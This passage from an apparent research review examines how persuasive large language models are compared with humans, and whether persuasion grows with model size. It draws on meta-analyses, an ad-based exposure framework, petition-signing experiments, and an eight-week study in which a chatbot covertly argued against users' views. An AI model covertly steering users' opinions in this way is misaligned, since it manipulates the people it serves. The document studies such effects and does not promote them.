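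*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, *Scientific Reports*, December 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The literature search ended in May 2025. Every study compared a language model with human persuaders, so the results show how persuasive the models were relative to people, not relative to a control group.

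On average, models and humans were about equally persuasive. The pooled difference is 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). If opinions have a standard deviation of 26 points on a 0–100 scale, as in one of the British samples, this is about half a point, with an interval from roughly −1 to 2.5. An earlier version of the analysis, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, pooled eight studies and gave almost the same result, 0.01.

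Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, reached a similar conclusion from 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. The AI communicators in those experiments included virtual assistants, robot journalists and AI doctors. They have no common measure of size, so the results can't be used to estimate how persuasiveness changes with size.

Results differ widely between the studies behind this average. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that 76% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Together with the published interval, this implies that the true gap between models and humans varies across studies by about 0.11 standard deviations, or about 3 points out of 100. That is more than the 1.83 percentage points that a tenfold increase in compute added in the British conversations.

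Some of this variation may come from differences in how the human persuaders communicated. Nearly half the participants come from Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper, where the human persuader appeared in a video. In Salvi and colleagues' study, the human persuader was another participant typing in a live debate.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether model family, format or domain explained the differences between studies. None was significant on its own. Combined in one equation, the three explained 82% of the variation, and several factors became significant. Dialogue did better than single messages by 0.49 standard deviations, and health topics did better than politics by 0.22. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did better than the GPT-4 models by 0.22, which would be surprising if newer models are more persuasive.

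The researchers warn that the equation may be overfitted, meaning that it may describe accidents of these particular studies. A count of the estimates shows why:

| Models | Single messages | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 5 (2 health, 2 politics, 1 propaganda) | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 2 (both health) | 2 (both politics) |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 | 0 | 3 (2 politics, 1 quiz) |

The equation has six coefficients, but the 12 estimates cover only seven combinations of model, format and domain (propaganda and the quiz count as one domain). Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, and its messages were about health while its dialogues were about politics. According to the equation, GPT-4 did 0.27 better in the political dialogues than in the health messages. The rest of the 0.49 advantage for dialogue depends on assuming that health topics help GPT-4 as much as they seemed to help the older models.

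The apparent advantage of the older models is even less certain. It comes mainly from comparing two papers on health messages. In one, people rated how effective GPT-3's vaccination messages seemed, while in the other, participants reported their policy views or intentions after reading GPT-4's stories. The difference between the models may therefore come from what the researchers measured.

Hölbling and colleagues also added the studies to the pool in order of date. The pooled estimate started slightly below human performance and rose to roughly match it. They caution that the rise may reflect the growing use of dialogue and personalization rather than better models.

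Their analysis compares families of models and doesn't include model size. Adding it would not help much. Even if the sizes were known, were unrelated to format, and had a standard deviation of one tenfold step in compute, a rough calculation suggests that an analysis of 12 estimates with this much variation between them would detect a slope of 1.83 pp only about half the time. The meta-analyses therefore provide evidence about how persuasive models have been relative to humans, but almost none about the slope.

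### Exposure and effect per exposure

Nearly all these studies guarantee that participants receive the persuasion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, call this "enforced exposure". Outside an experiment, a persuader must first get people's attention. Chen and colleagues' 2025 framework separates these steps, following the political scientist John Zaller, who distinguished receiving a message from accepting it. Their reasoning amounts to a simple product:

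people persuaded = people approached × share who engage × effect per conversation

To measure the middle term, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. One version, which offered a dollar, reached 8,253 people, of whom 102 wrote at least one message and 73 at least two. If the same share of 130 million American adults wrote at least two messages and each conversation had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes.

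Model size can affect only part of this product. If a larger model had a lasting effect of 7 pp instead of 5, the campaign would gain 40% more votes. The gain would be about the same if the original model kept all 102 people who wrote to it talking, instead of 73. The other 8,151 people who saw the advertisement never wrote to the chatbot, so its size made no difference to them. Averaged over everyone who saw the advertisement, a slope of 1.83 pp per tenfold increase in compute would shrink to about 0.016 pp.

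*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a similarly low response rate from a campaign in the 2026 midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. The reply rate was 1.7%, compared with roughly 1% in the Meta test, though a single campaign is weak evidence.

Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. I would not put much weight on this comparison, because they assume that chatbots work as well in real campaigns as in experiments, while advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. At the median, advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

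The two experiments behind the framework each used a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the second, so they provide evidence about the level of persuasion and its cost, but not about the effect of model size. The framework's main implication for scaling is that the slope per conversation can differ enormously from the slope per person approached.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

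The most realistic test so far took place inside ordinary chatbot use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly gave 3,160 people one of three experiences:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

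Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers equate these effects with 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no policy question. The open conversation was therefore about 11 times as effective on the first measure and 21 times on the second, so this comparison also depends on the scale. If opinions have a standard deviation of 26 to 30 points on a 0–100 scale, the effects would be about 1 point and 9 to 11 points. The larger figure is close to what the British experiments found, so the open conversation seems to have been fairly typical.

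Openness probably doesn't explain the gap. When Costello and colleagues told some people that the AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, the AI's effect did not detectably change. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's aim and instructions made it less persuasive. Fading over time may explain some of the gap, since the covert arguments were spread over eight weeks. But more than a third of the effect of the British conversations remained after a month, so fading alone probably wouldn't reduce an effect to a tenth.

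The more likely explanation is that people had much less contact with the arguments. The topic may have come up rarely, and a chatbot answering some other question has little room to argue about economic policy. Ordinary users rarely get sustained argument for one stance, although chatbots routinely use persuasive techniques. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated everyday conversations with five models and found at least one technique, most often an appeal to logic, in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. They did not measure changes in opinion or vary model size.

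Velez and colleagues varied how the chatbot tried to persuade people but did not vary the size of the model. Their results show the level of the effect for only one policy. The implications for how persuasion changes with model size depend on why the covert effect was so small.

Perhaps about a tenth of people had a serious exchange on the topic and changed their views as much as they would have in an open conversation, while everyone else's views stayed the same. The slope would then also be about a tenth as large, falling from 1.83 to roughly 0.17 pp per tenfold increase in compute. Alternatively, everyone may have met a few weak arguments and changed their views a little, in which case the open-conversation slope is a poor guide. Larger models might be much better at working an argument into an answer about something else, or a brief aside might be too short for their advantages to matter.

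A direct test would need about 120,000 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 percentage points between two models, assuming that answers have a standard deviation of 15 points after accounting for initial opinions. It would be more practical to estimate separately how model size affects how often the topic comes up and how much each exchange changes people's minds.

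### Attitudes and actions

Campaigns often want people to act, for example by signing a petition, as well as agree. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both agreement and action in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants talked to a commercial model about one of eight real petitions and could then sign it with their name and email address. Control participants talked about a neutral topic instead.

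The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also increased donations to the organization behind it, though only by £0.08 on average in the first experiment. This effect on real giving fits the expert-human study, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

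The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few points, the standard formula gives wide 95% intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, so a moderate positive relation is still possible.

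The results for the information prompt are stronger evidence, because the researchers assigned it at random to large groups:

| Experiment | Outcome | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Support for the petition | +0.20 SD | +0.07 SD |
| First | Signing | +12 pp | +13 pp |
| Second | Signing | +16 pp | +20 pp |

In the first experiment, the prompt nearly tripled the effect on attitudes but left signing almost unchanged. In the second, it was again among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. The best for getting signatures was a prompt that let the model choose among all the other strategies, with an effect of 23.7 percentage points.

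These results matter for scaling if larger models persuade people mainly by supplying more information, because their advantage would then appear in attitudes but might not appear in signatures. Larger models might instead be better at helping someone plan when to act, or at choosing a suitable strategy, which could make the slope for actions positive. A slope measured on attitudes can't distinguish between these cases.

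The experiments themselves can't isolate the effect of model size either, because they compared models from several companies, which differ in post-training and mostly have undisclosed sizes. The rise in signing between the two experiments is also poor evidence that models became more persuasive. The effect of the information prompt, which the researchers used both times, grew from about 12 to 16 percentage points, but they had replaced two of the petitions and most of the models.

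Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. The researchers report that supporters' lack of room to move up the attitude scale did not fully explain this difference. Among committed supporters, attitude change could therefore be almost unrelated to model size even if larger models were much better at getting them to act.
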